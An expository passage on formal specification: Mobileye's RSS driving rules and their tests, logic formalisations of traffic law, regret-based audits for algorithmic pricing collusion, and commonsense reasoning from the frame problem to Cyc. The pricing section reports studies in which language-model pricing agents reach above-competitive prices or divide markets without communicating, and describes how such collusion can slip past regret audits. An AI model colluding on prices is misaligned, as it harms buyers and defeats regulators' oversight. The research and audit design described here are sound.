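RSS has a matching formula for sideways distance. The distance must be large enough that if each car drifts towards the other for the reaction time and then brakes its sideways motion, a small margin remains between them. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions at once, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side, they are already too close lengthwise, so when one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting, and neither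 has to slow down.

Each car works out its response to every other car separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the responses never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that would also make a car speed up when another car approached fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate because of one car and brake because of another, and the proof would fail.

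A green light gives a car priority at a junction but does not entitle it to hit someone. If another car is stuck in the junction after running a red light, and there is enough distance to stop, the car with the green light must brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove from these definitions that no collisions occur if every road user always responds properly. They call this result "utopia". The induction above proves it for two cars in plain view of each other. When a third car hides them from each other, the proof relies on that car responding properly to both.

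### Testing the assumptions

**Perception.** The safe-distance formula treats the measured gap and speeds as exact. Hasuo lists errors in position and object recognition as an open problem, and names neural networks as a major source. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If the subsystems' errors are independent and each makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, both would err in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Bad weather undermines this independence, because rain, fog and snow weaken the signals of cameras, radar and laser scanners alike.

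*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that road conditions vary so much that RSS cannot easily guarantee safety without making cars overcautious. On snow, a car may brake at only about 2 m/s². If the car ahead is on a cleared stretch and can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows from 56.5 to almost 120 metres.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to adjust the RSS parameters to driving conditions. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, labels the road surface dry, wet or snowy. A lookup table converts the label into a friction value, which sets the braking limits in the RSS formula. The model also estimates visibility, and the gap widens when visibility is poor.

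In a simulation, the car followed another that suddenly braked to a stop. With parameters fixed for a dry road and good visibility, it succeeded in 81.5% of runs overall and 50% of those on snow. With adjusted parameters, it succeeded in all 54 runs. In most of the failures on snow, the car left its lane because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed. The gap was usually long enough to prevent a rear-end collision. Tyres have limited grip, and braking leaves less of it for steering. The original RSS treats lengthwise and sideways motion separately, so Yang and colleagues added a limit on the two combined.

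The guarantee now depends on a neural network's labels. Before extra training, the network labelled surface, weather, time of day and lighting all correctly in 42.5% of test images. After training, the figure rose to 98.3%, but the test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and the researchers had added the snow as a texture overlay. A car at 20 m/s also travels 40 metres between labels.

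RSS treats pedestrians like slow vehicles with their own reaction times and priorities. Someone standing in a residential street, assumed to react in half a second and to accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², gets a protected radius of 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a radius of about 15 metres, but their formula gives about 5 metres with the same parameters.

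Right of way matters more than these distances. When the light is red for pedestrians, a car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A car may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not dash into the road. Traffic could hardly move without such assumptions, but they mean that a car can comply with RSS and still kill someone.

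The fifth rule covers some cases in which other drivers break the rules. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else. Mobileye's own explanation, *responsibility sensitive safety*, gives the example of veering across a lane line to avoid a sudden obstacle, even though crossing the line breaks a traffic rule. If no such manoeuvre exists, the crash happens, and RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly. This definition of responsibility is much narrower than the definitions of harm and blame that causal theorists use.

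Under RSS, a crash can happen without anyone being responsible. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle. The follower sees the vehicle too late and hits it. The follower is not responsible because RSS allowed it to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. To rule out this crash at 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², the follower would have to stay 45 metres back at all times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because ordinary motorway drivers keep a much shorter distance.

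### Proofs by machine, and manoeuvres with a goal

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models and verifies the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X.

Hasuo's group developed a logic for deriving new RSS rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains its basic statement, written {A} α {B} : S. This means that if A is true when the car begins manoeuvre α, the manoeuvre finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For the following-distance rule, A is "the gap is greater than d_min", α is the proper response, B is "the car has stopped" and S is "no collision".

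Proofs in this form can be joined. If {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} hold, then carrying out α followed by β leads from A to C. The group used this to derive a rule for pulling over, where a car must change lanes and stop at a chosen place. Under the original rule, the car could brake safely but might stop in a lane of traffic. The group's rule guarantees that the car avoids a collision and reaches its goal.

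Every driving situation still needs its own rule and proof, and the number of situations is enormous. Hasuo addresses this by using RSS as a runtime monitor, which carries out the proper response when the last RSS condition that still holds is about to fail. In a situation with no rule, the car's usual controller stays in control without a guarantee. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the group's logic to such designs.

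### Traffic law in temporal logic

A car that never causes a collision can still break the law, for example by overtaking on the wrong side. Since RSS leaves out most of the highway code, several groups have tried to translate traffic law into logic.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of this work, gives the example of a rule that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the junction. The formula G (red → F stopped) is too weak, because a car that runs the light and parks a mile later satisfies it. The temporal operator U, read "until", can rule this out. "p U q" means that q becomes true at some moment and p holds at every moment before then. The rule becomes G (red → (outside U stopped)), where "outside" means that the car has not entered the junction. This version still requires a stop when the light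 turns green as the car arrives, and cars that were already crossing when the light changed violate it.

Vague wording makes traffic rules hard to formalise. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), which translates the rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic and tests them on recorded traffic, describes traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined. A German project with a car manufacturer and a law firm formalised 111 rules for highway driving, according to *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). It gave many terms two definitions, one sufficient and one necessary. Suppose lawyers agree that a car within 10 metres is certainly "near" and that a car beyond 50 metres certainly is not. A program can then classify both, but a car at 30 metres meets only the necessary definition,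 so the formal version leaves that case open, as the law does.

Precise rules can also contradict each other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes writing each rule as an automaton with clocks and running several together, so that a verifier can search for situations in which no action satisfies them all. Mobileye's swerve across a lane line is such a conflict, and resolving it means deciding which rule takes priority. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the RSS rules in a logic of obligation and permission so that their implications can be derived. It treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

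### The IEEE standard and current use

The engineering association IEEE has taken up the part of RSS that concerns other people's behaviour. Its standard 2846, published in 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions that safety models must consider about what other road users may reasonably do. IEEE (2026) reports that a companion guide came out in April 2025 and that an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user. Eight companies vote in the working group, including Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox but not Mobileye.

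The guide describes how developers can find values or ranges for the assumptions, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, complying with the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Mobileye was already using RSS in its test fleet in 2019. Elektrobit (2026), a software supplier, says that Mobileye's self-driving system is being tested at several sites in Europe and North America. CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that Mobileye plans to put about 100 robotaxis in a large American city from 2027 and about 17,000 into service over five years. Fleet size is weak evidence of how well RSS works, which depends on how often its assumptions fail in traffic and what happens when they do.

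Researchers also use RSS to judge other systems. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that generates dangerous driving by one car to test another. To decide who was responsible for a crash, the method replays the dangerous car's path and replaces the tested car's response with that of a reference driver. The main reference driver brakes gradually as the danger grows, which is closer to human driving than a model that switches between "safe" and "unsafe", and the method uses RSS as a secondary check.

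## Pricing algorithms: an economic test for collusion

Sellers increasingly let software set their prices. Collusion, in which competing sellers keep prices above the level competition would produce, traditionally requires people to reach an understanding. Experiments suggest that pricing programs can learn to keep prices this high by trial and error, without exchanging messages. Because the harm is economic, researchers who want to specify acceptable behaviour have turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

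### How programs learn to keep prices high

Suppose two sellers each pay 2 for every unit they sell, and prices are whole numbers. In each round, 100 buyers take the cheaper offer, provided it costs no more than 10, and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 10, each sells 50 units at a profit of 8 and earns 400. Either could charge 9, take all 100 buyers and earn 700. But if the other seller then cuts its price to 3 for five rounds and the first has to match it, each earns only 50 a round. The seller that cut its price first earns 950 over six rounds, but would have earned 2,400 if both had stayed at 10, so a seller that expects this punishment has a reason not to compete.

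In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could discover such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each choice. The program usually picks the choice with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the table. In Calvano and colleagues' 2018 working paper, the sellers had constant unit costs, and a seller with a lower price attracted more buyers, but not all of them.

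The programs consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating. A price cut set off a period of punishment, after which prices gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues got similar results when they gave the sellers different costs or changed the number of sellers.

Researchers disagree about whether the programs in these simulations learned to collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, who concluded that the simulations don't show that such programs systematically learn to collude. Abada and Lambin traced seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration, meaning that a program may settle on a high price because it never properly tested a lower one. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations instead of simulations and found that prices rose substantially after both firms in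 a two-firm market switched to algorithmic pricing.

Q-learning is also less practical for a real seller because it often needs long training and competitors may be able to exploit it, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). A seller can avoid the training by describing the task to a language model in words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices and found that they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went, so a regulator could learn little by searching the instructions for a plan to collude. Their analysis, updated in August 2026, identifies concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices.

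Other experiments have had similar results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models sold several goods and divided the market between them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Keppo and colleagues that prices rose by about 22%, but by only 7 to 10% when the competing agents differed from one another.

### Low regret as a specification

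Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a definition of non-collusive behaviour that applies to any pricing program, however it works inside. Under this definition, a seller is not colluding if it is doing approximately as well as it can, given what its competitors charge. The seller's calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, measures how far it falls short.

Take a record of T rounds. Let p_t be the price that the seller charged in round t and c its unit cost. Let x_t(p) be the number of units it would have sold at price p in that round, with its rivals' prices as they actually were. Its profit at that price is u_t(p) = (p − c) x_t(p). Finally, let σ be a replacement rule, such as "charge 9 wherever you charged 10, and leave your other prices alone". The regret is:

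R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

This is the most that the seller could have added to its average profit by consistently replacing each of its prices with another. The specification requires R to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. In the example, with both sellers charging the same price in every round:

| Price | Each earns | Best alternative | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
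| 10 | 400 | charge 9, earn 700 | 300 |
| 5 | 150 | charge 4, earn 200 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | charge 3, earn 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | none as good | 0 |

The test flags a price of 10 and passes a price of 3. It also passes 4, because a seller that undercuts to 3 doubles its sales but halves its profit on each unit.

The replacement rule matters when a seller knows something about demand. Suppose that on three days out of four, buyers will pay at most 4, and only the first seller knows which days those are. The second seller always charges 10. The first charges 4 on the weak days and earns 200, and charges 10 on the strong days and earns 400, for an average of 250. Charging 4 every day would earn 200 and charging 9 every day would average 175. No single price does better than 250, so a test that compared the seller only with the best single price would pass it. But charging 9 instead of 10 on the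 strong days would have earned 300 more on one day in four, so the seller's calibrated regret is 75. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue for the stricter measure. A later paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), shows that the weaker test can allow high prices even when no seller has private information.

A seller can satisfy the specification whatever its rivals do, and some known learning algorithms provably do so. If every seller satisfies it, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no seller would gain by departing from the price it is charging, even if it can infer something about the other sellers' prices from its own.

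### What the regulator has to observe

The formula uses sales at prices the seller did not charge, which nobody can observe directly. The 2024 test estimates them by having the seller choose its prices partly at random. In each round, the seller records the probability of each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. If it charged 9 with a probability of one in ten and sold 100 units, the regulator counts 1,000 units at 9 for that round, and none at 9 for rounds when the seller charged another price. On average, this gives the correct figure of 100. The regulator then calculates the regret, adds a margin of error and compares the total with a threshold.

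The regulator doesn't need the program's source code or rival sellers' prices, but it does need to trust the recorded probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers could use cryptography to prove that they drew their prices from those probabilities.

The test may also need a lot of data. Let k be the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, π the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price, α the acceptable chance of error and r the target regret per buyer. The following number of rounds is enough to pass sellers with regret of at most r and fail those with at least 2r, each with probability at least 1 − α:

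T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p_max/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

The example has ten prices, up to 10, and the regret at a price of 10 is 3 per buyer, so that price clearly fails with r = 1.5. If the seller tries each price at least 1% of the time and α is 5%, the formula gives about 750 million rounds, or 24 years at one round per second. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang ran their simulations for only a million rounds. They still recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

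The refined test no longer requires sellers to try every price. For a price the seller never tried, the regulator assumes the highest sales compatible with the data. Raising a price never increases sales in this model, so the regulator uses the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did try. A seller that always charges 3 and sells 50 units would fail, because the regulator assumes it could have sold 50 units at 10. If it occasionally tries 4 and sells nothing, the regulator can rule out sales at every higher price too, and the seller passes.

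The test's result applies only to the recorded behaviour. A program might randomly select at the start whether to collude, and if it selected competition, the record would show no sign of collusion. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no test based on such records can reliably estimate the regret of the program itself. The test therefore gives weaker assurance than the proofs about ACAS X, which covered every situation in the model.

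### High prices that pass and honest sellers that fail

A regulator often knows only a range for the seller's cost, so the test uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the lowest regret. If the two sellers charging 10 had a unit cost of 8, each would earn 100, and a seller who undercut to 9 would also earn 100, so their regret would be zero. A regulator who considers 8 plausible therefore has to pass them, although their true cost is 2. If the regulator can establish that the cost is at most 5, the lowest possible regret is 150 and they fail.

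Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in a simulation of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, so a threshold of 0.006 would flag it only if the test used the true cost. The programs had the correct costs and weren't trying to deceive anyone. One remedy is for companies that supply pricing software to log the costs sellers enter.

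*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level even if one seller has no calibrated regret and the other never reacts to anything. In the example, suppose the second seller picks 6 or 10 at random, with equal probability. The first seller's best response is to charge 9. It then sells to everyone when its rival charges 10, and earns 350 on average. Charging 5 would always undercut the rival but earn only 300. The second seller sells to everyone when it charges 6, and earns 200 on average. Buyers pay 7.50 on average, and both sellers earn far more than the 50 each would earn at a price of 3.

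The first seller passes the test, but the second fails because it could have earned 600 by charging 8 every time against its rival's price of 9. But it has no reason to charge 8, since the first seller would learn to charge 7. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that an audit would catch the second seller, and that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers have no calibrated regret. The guarantee therefore depends on every seller being subject to the rule, much as RSS rules out all collisions only if every road user responds properly.

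Xu and colleagues describe how companies can profit from shared randomness in a way that barely shows in any one company's records. Suppose two companies each bid a random amount between 0 and 1 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If the bids are independent, the auctioneer receives 2/3 on average. If the bids always match, the auctioneer receives only 1/2 on average, yet each company's bids, viewed alone, look exactly the same.

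Two companies that use the same language model might produce such matching bids without intending to. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models with three prompts each. After they removed the variation explained by each order's features, bids from the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models. They argue that a regret test would miss this weak effect, but they assume that honest companies' bids already contain similar noise, and they rely partly on simulations rather than a general proof.

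A seller can have high regret simply because it prices badly or learns slowly. Suppose it keeps its price at 6 while its rival charges 3. It sells nothing when it could have earned 50 a round by matching that price, so its average regret is 50, although it harms only itself. If it corrects the mistake after 100 rounds, its average regret falls to 5 by round 1,000, but it could fail an earlier audit. Hartline and colleagues accept that their test cannot clear such sellers, but argue that good algorithms are readily available, so the law can reasonably expect sellers to use one.

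### Retaliation and competition law

The regret formula holds rivals' prices fixed, so it counts the extra 300 from charging 9 instead of 10 but not the price war that may follow. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they regard high prices sustained by the threat of retaliation as collusion. But a seller may independently expect its rivals to match any price cut, and it would then have to act against its own long-term interest to pass the test. Hartline and colleagues cite Judge Breyer, who doubted that a court could make a firm ignore how its rivals would probably respond to its prices.

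Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain through reward and punishment. A regret test cannot distinguish these from high prices set by mistake. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) looks for the punishments directly. An auditor takes programs that have stopped learning, works out what price each would set in every situation, and maps how one set of prices leads to the next. In tests on Q-learning programs, some features of the map, such as how many routes pass through a single point, correlated strongly with a standard measure of collusive profit. Unlike the regret test, this method requires access to the programs.

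American competition law is mainly concerned with how sellers came to charge high prices. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that the main federal provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, and that similar prices are not enough without further evidence of coordination. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court found no liability for Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software, because they had not agreed with each other to use it or follow its recommendations. The court indicated that pooling confidential information through such software could lead to a different result.

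Several states have since passed laws on pricing software. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that covers any pricing method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data. The law bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the price the method recommends. New York and Connecticut have restricted software that coordinates rents. *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing* (Morgan, 2026) notes that investigators still have to find out which companies share data and whether this leads to coordination.

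These laws mostly address shared tools and data. They appear not to cover two sellers whose separately developed programs each learned to charge 10, though those sellers would fail a regret test if the regulator knew their costs. To use the test as law, a legislature would have to make high regret itself illegal and choose the threshold, which is a political decision, like setting a public limit on risk. Hartline, Wang and Zhang also discuss rules that would apply before any sale. A regulator could ban pricing programs that lack a proof that they meet a formal specification, or require sellers to attach a "pricing wrapper", proposed by Chassang and Ortner, which acts as a runtime monitor and keeps regret low whatever the program inside it does.

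## Cracking an egg: everyday knowledge written in logic

The formulas for aircraft, cars and prices use a few measurable quantities, such as distance, speed and cost. Most instructions that people give each other rely on far more knowledge. Someone told to "crack an egg into the bowl" has to know that shells break, liquids fall and a bowl must be the right way up. Researchers have been trying to write this kind of knowledge in logic since the late 1950s. Most wanted machines to reason with it, but engineers would need the same knowledge to specify everyday behaviour formally.

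### Reasoning from written facts

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, presented the idea at a conference in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposes a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology progress report, McCarthy and Minsky explain that people would instruct it in declarative as well as imperative sentences. They could tell it facts and leave it to work out what to do.

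In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program starts with the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that people can walk around a home and drive around a county. From these it deduces that walking to the car and then driving will get him to the airport. The deduction ends in a sentence in the form of a command, which the program then carries out.

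In the late 1970s, Patrick Hayes proposed naive physics, a project to build a formal theory of what ordinary people know about objects, liquids, heat and movement. According to *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* (Johnston and Williams, 2007), Hayes urged researchers to give up "toy worlds", such as a table with a few blocks on it. He expected a realistic theory to be orders of magnitude larger than a theory of a toy world and to need new methods.

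### What an action leaves unchanged

Even the table with blocks is harder to describe than it looks. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a survey of the field, gives a rule for moving a block: if someone puts block b₁ on block b₂ at time t, then b₁ is on b₂ at time t + 1. Suppose block C is on the table while someone puts A on B. Anyone can see that C is still on the table afterwards, but this doesn't follow from the rule, which mentions only the block that moved. The theory needs a second rule, called a frame axiom:

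- if PutOn(b₁, b₂, t) and b₃ ≠ b₁, then On(b₃, x, t + 1) ⇔ On(b₃, x, t)

In words, every other block stays on whatever it was on before. If the blocks also have colours, the theory needs another rule that moving a block doesn't change its colour, and another that painting a block doesn't move it. With 20 actions and 50 properties, it could need nearly 1,000 such rules. McCarthy and Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The problem didn't arise with the water tank because one number described the whole state, and the equations gave its next value.

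One shortcut is a general rule that every fact stays true unless something changes it. Ordinary logic handles this badly because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a conclusion. If "the gun is still loaded" follows from what we know now, it must still follow after we learn that someone took the bullets out. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, a program adds a statement that the only things with a certain property are those the theory forces to have it, then uses ordinary deduction. Applied to change, the added statement means roughly that nothing changes unless it has to.

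### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed that this rule fails on a very simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey called Fred. The theory contains the following:

1. At the start, Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting with a loaded gun kills Fred.
4. Everything else stays the same, except for a set of changes that must be as small as possible.

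Two histories satisfy all four statements:

| Action | Changes in the expected history | Changes in the absurd history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | the gun becomes loaded | the gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | none | the gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | none |

In the expected history, the gun is loaded when it is fired, so statement 3 forces Fred's death. In the absurd one, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait, and Fred survives. Removing that change would leave the gun loaded, and Fred would have to die instead. So neither set of changes can be reduced without adding a different change, and circumscription accepts both histories. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every accepted history, so it doesn't follow that Fred dies.

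The rule allows the absurd history because it limits how much changes without taking causes into account. One later repair uses the event calculus, a logic in which a fact holds if an earlier event made it true and no event since then has made it false. Murray Shanahan's version assumes that the lists of events and their effects are complete before working out what is true at each moment. The list of effects includes "loading makes the gun loaded" but nothing about waiting, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it, and Fred dies.

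This works only if the lists are complete. *Problem Page*, Miller and Morgenstern's collection of challenges for the field, includes a "cruel and unusual" version by Hayes in which "something else" happens instead of the wait. A loaded gun left untouched for five minutes stays loaded, but a red-hot branding iron cools in that time. A gun left on a table in a public place for two years will probably be gone. Deciding what changes during a wait therefore requires knowing that hot metal cools and that people steal unattended things.

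It is also a mistake to assume that a problem's description includes everything that happens and everything people know. In another problem in the collection, Alice and Bob are planning a surprise present for their sister, whose birthday is in two weeks. Miller and Morgenstern count it as a weakness if a theory implies that nothing else will happen in those two weeks, or that the sister knows nothing at all.

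### The egg and its variants

Ernest Davis contributed the egg-cracking problem to the collection in 1997. A cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, then pulls the shell apart over the bowl. The contents fall in with the yolk unbroken, leaving the cook holding the two halves of the shell. The task is to describe this formally. Davis also asks what happens if the cook moves very slowly or very quickly, if the bowl is upside down or made of paper, or if the egg is hard-boiled or replaced by a coconut.

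According to Miller and Morgenstern, a good solution should have a core that other problems can reuse, and it should handle a wide range of variants. McCarthy called the second quality elaboration tolerance. A short theory shows why it is hard to achieve:

1. If the cook hits the egg on the bowl with a force between f_min and f_max, the shell cracks.
2. If the cook pulls a cracked shell apart, it opens.
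3. If a shell opens above a bowl, its contents fall towards the bowl.
4. Whatever falls towards a bowl ends up in it.

Together, these rules prove that the contents end up in the bowl. But most of Davis's variants make one of the rules false:

| Variant | Rule that fails | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Paper bowl | 1 | the edge is harder than the shell |
| Coconut | 1 | the force suits the shell |
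| Hard-boiled egg | 3 | the contents are liquid |
| Upside-down bowl | 4 | the open side faces up |
| Bowl smaller than the egg | 4 | the contents fit |

Each repair means rewriting an existing rule. The theory also doesn't cover the yolk, so it can't show that the yolk stays whole. To do that, it would need rules about how far the yolk falls and what it lands on, as well as frame axioms stating that the bowl stays still and the halves stay in the cook's fingers.

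Three researchers published full attempts, all using logics designed for actions and their effects. Vladimir Lifschitz presented his at a symposium in 1998, Leora Morgenstern published hers in 2001 and Shanahan published his in 2004. The abstract of Morgenstern's 52-page article calls the theory "mid-sized", meaning larger than the Yale shooting problem but far smaller than the biggest databases of everyday knowledge. In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, a 25-page article based on the event calculus, Shanahan also asks how a robot's contact with the world could give the symbols their meaning. A robot can't use a rule about cracked shells if it can't tell from its camera whether a shell is cracked.

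Johnston and Williams list what a successful theory may have to cover: position, shape, solids, liquids, viscosity, cracking, gravity, containment, and the cook's abilities and wishes. They report that Morgenstern found it difficult to describe in logic how a liquid flows from the egg to the bowl, or how an object falls. They call all three theories brittle when the problem changes. However, they don't discuss each variant, and they were promoting a rival method.

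Johnston and Williams used a simulation in which the eggshell is 60 particles joined by 90 links, which break if stretched too far. A crack is a row of broken links, so nobody has to write a rule about cracks. The programmer can replace the egg with a coconut by changing the shape and making it stiffer. Johnston and Williams found this far easier than writing axioms, although they had to adjust the shell's properties by hand until it cracked at a plausible height. They did not formally compare the two approaches.

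Each simulation run shows what happens to only one egg with one set of values, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee. A proof covers every egg that satisfies its premises, even if nobody knows the exact shape or force. For example, the theory in *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) can prove that liquid can be poured from one container to another, given only a rough description of the containers' shapes and movements. The theory assumes that the solid objects move slowly, and the journal version of the paper takes 39 pages to cover this one task.

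### Cyc: millions of facts written by hand

Perhaps these theories were brittle because they were too small. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 to collect everyday knowledge on a much larger scale. His staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things when they die. They divided the knowledge into contexts that may contradict each other. Vampires exist in a context about fiction, for example, but not in one about biology.

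By 2017, Cyc held roughly 25 million assertions. Estimates of the labour of building it range from about 1,000 to 2,000 person-years. Customers have used it mainly for specialised work, such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records at the Cleveland Clinic and organising information about terrorism.

Opinions of the results differ widely. Lenat, who died in 2023, argued that Cyc could provide the reliable and explainable reasoning that language models lack. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called the project a catastrophic failure because it needed an endless supply of hand-written knowledge and could not learn by itself. Johnston and Williams thought that systems like Cyc might suit general questions, such as which tools can break an egg, but could not reason in depth about a specific situation. It is hard to say who is right, because most of Cyc is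 private and it has had few independent evaluations.

Cyc's tolerance of contradictions also limits its use as a specification. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including "the egg is in the bowl" and "the egg is not in the bowl". A proof would therefore have to stay within contexts that are consistent with each other, and someone would have to choose which contexts apply to the kitchen.

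### Why so much remains unformalised

In his survey, Davis takes common sense to mean roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows. He thinks only one part of it, the representation of time, is close to solved. Researchers have done considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, but much remains unknown. They know little about how to formalise everyday knowledge of biology, social institutions or language.

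Everyday knowledge is hard to formalise partly because ordinary words have several meanings. Davis gives four uses of "in": soup is in a bowl, Boise is in Idaho, a reflection is in a mirror, and a crack is in a bowl. A formal specification that the egg must end up "in the bowl" has to use the first meaning. A geometric definition must also specify whether an egg with half its white hanging over the edge counts as "in" the bowl.

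Exceptions cause more trouble. Davis describes a robot waiter that fetches a drink for a guest. It should not use a broken or dirty glass, or one with soap or a cockroach in it. An engineer can add these four conditions to the specification, but a glass that smells of petrol satisfies all of them. Unlike the specification for sorting a list, which was complete after two conditions, this one has no point at which the engineer can stop adding them.

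People also draw many conclusions that are only probably true. Davis lists 14 kinds of such inference, including inferring from puddles in the street that it has rained, and finds no established theory of how they fit together. Even when all the premises are certain, no program can settle every question in first-order logic, the language of most of these theories. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a suitable program will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the program may run forever.

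Some researchers have made progress by restricting what the machine may do. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers* presents a theory in which nothing moves unless something handles it or it falls. This can be true around an agent that avoids any action that would break the rule, though it is not true in general. The theory also treats objects as never created or destroyed. This assumption works for toys in a box, less well for liquids, and badly for an egg, which becomes two pieces of shell and a puddle when cracked.

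### Good answers without axioms

Davis and Marcus (2015) called progress on common sense "extremely slow". Their examples of common-sense questions included whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether a salad can be made from a polyester shirt. Today's language models answer such questions easily. They can also explain why a coconut won't crack on a glass bowl, without relying on hand-written axioms about coconuts. Training on huge amounts of text has given them much of the knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to write down.

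This knowledge is already useful in systems with formal rules. Yang and colleagues used a vision-language model to adjust a car's braking limits without defining snow in logic, though no proof covers the images the model mislabels. Rewording can change what a language model does, as Fish and colleagues found with pricing instructions. A good answer to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another version well, and Davis's egg problem was meant to test the handling of such variants.

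Suppose a kitchen robot controlled by a language model cracks 10,000 eggs without a mistake. If the trials are independent, an engineer can be 95% confident that the robot fails less than about 0.03% of the time in kitchens like the test kitchen. That would be more than good enough for most cooks, but the test is weak evidence about kitchens with paper bowls, and it doesn't rule out a failure on the next egg. A proof would cover every egg and bowl described by its world model, but the engineer would first need a formula that defines cracking an egg properly and a correct theory of shells and liquids.

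The robot wouldn't have to reason with that theory. Davis compares this with programs that solve differential equations numerically. Mathematicians can prove such a program correct using axioms about real numbers that appear nowhere in its code. Similarly, a theory of egg-cracking could serve as a specification for a neural network that contains no logical rules. Language models can help to draft such theories, but someone still has to check even a fluent draft for gaps like those in the four rules above.

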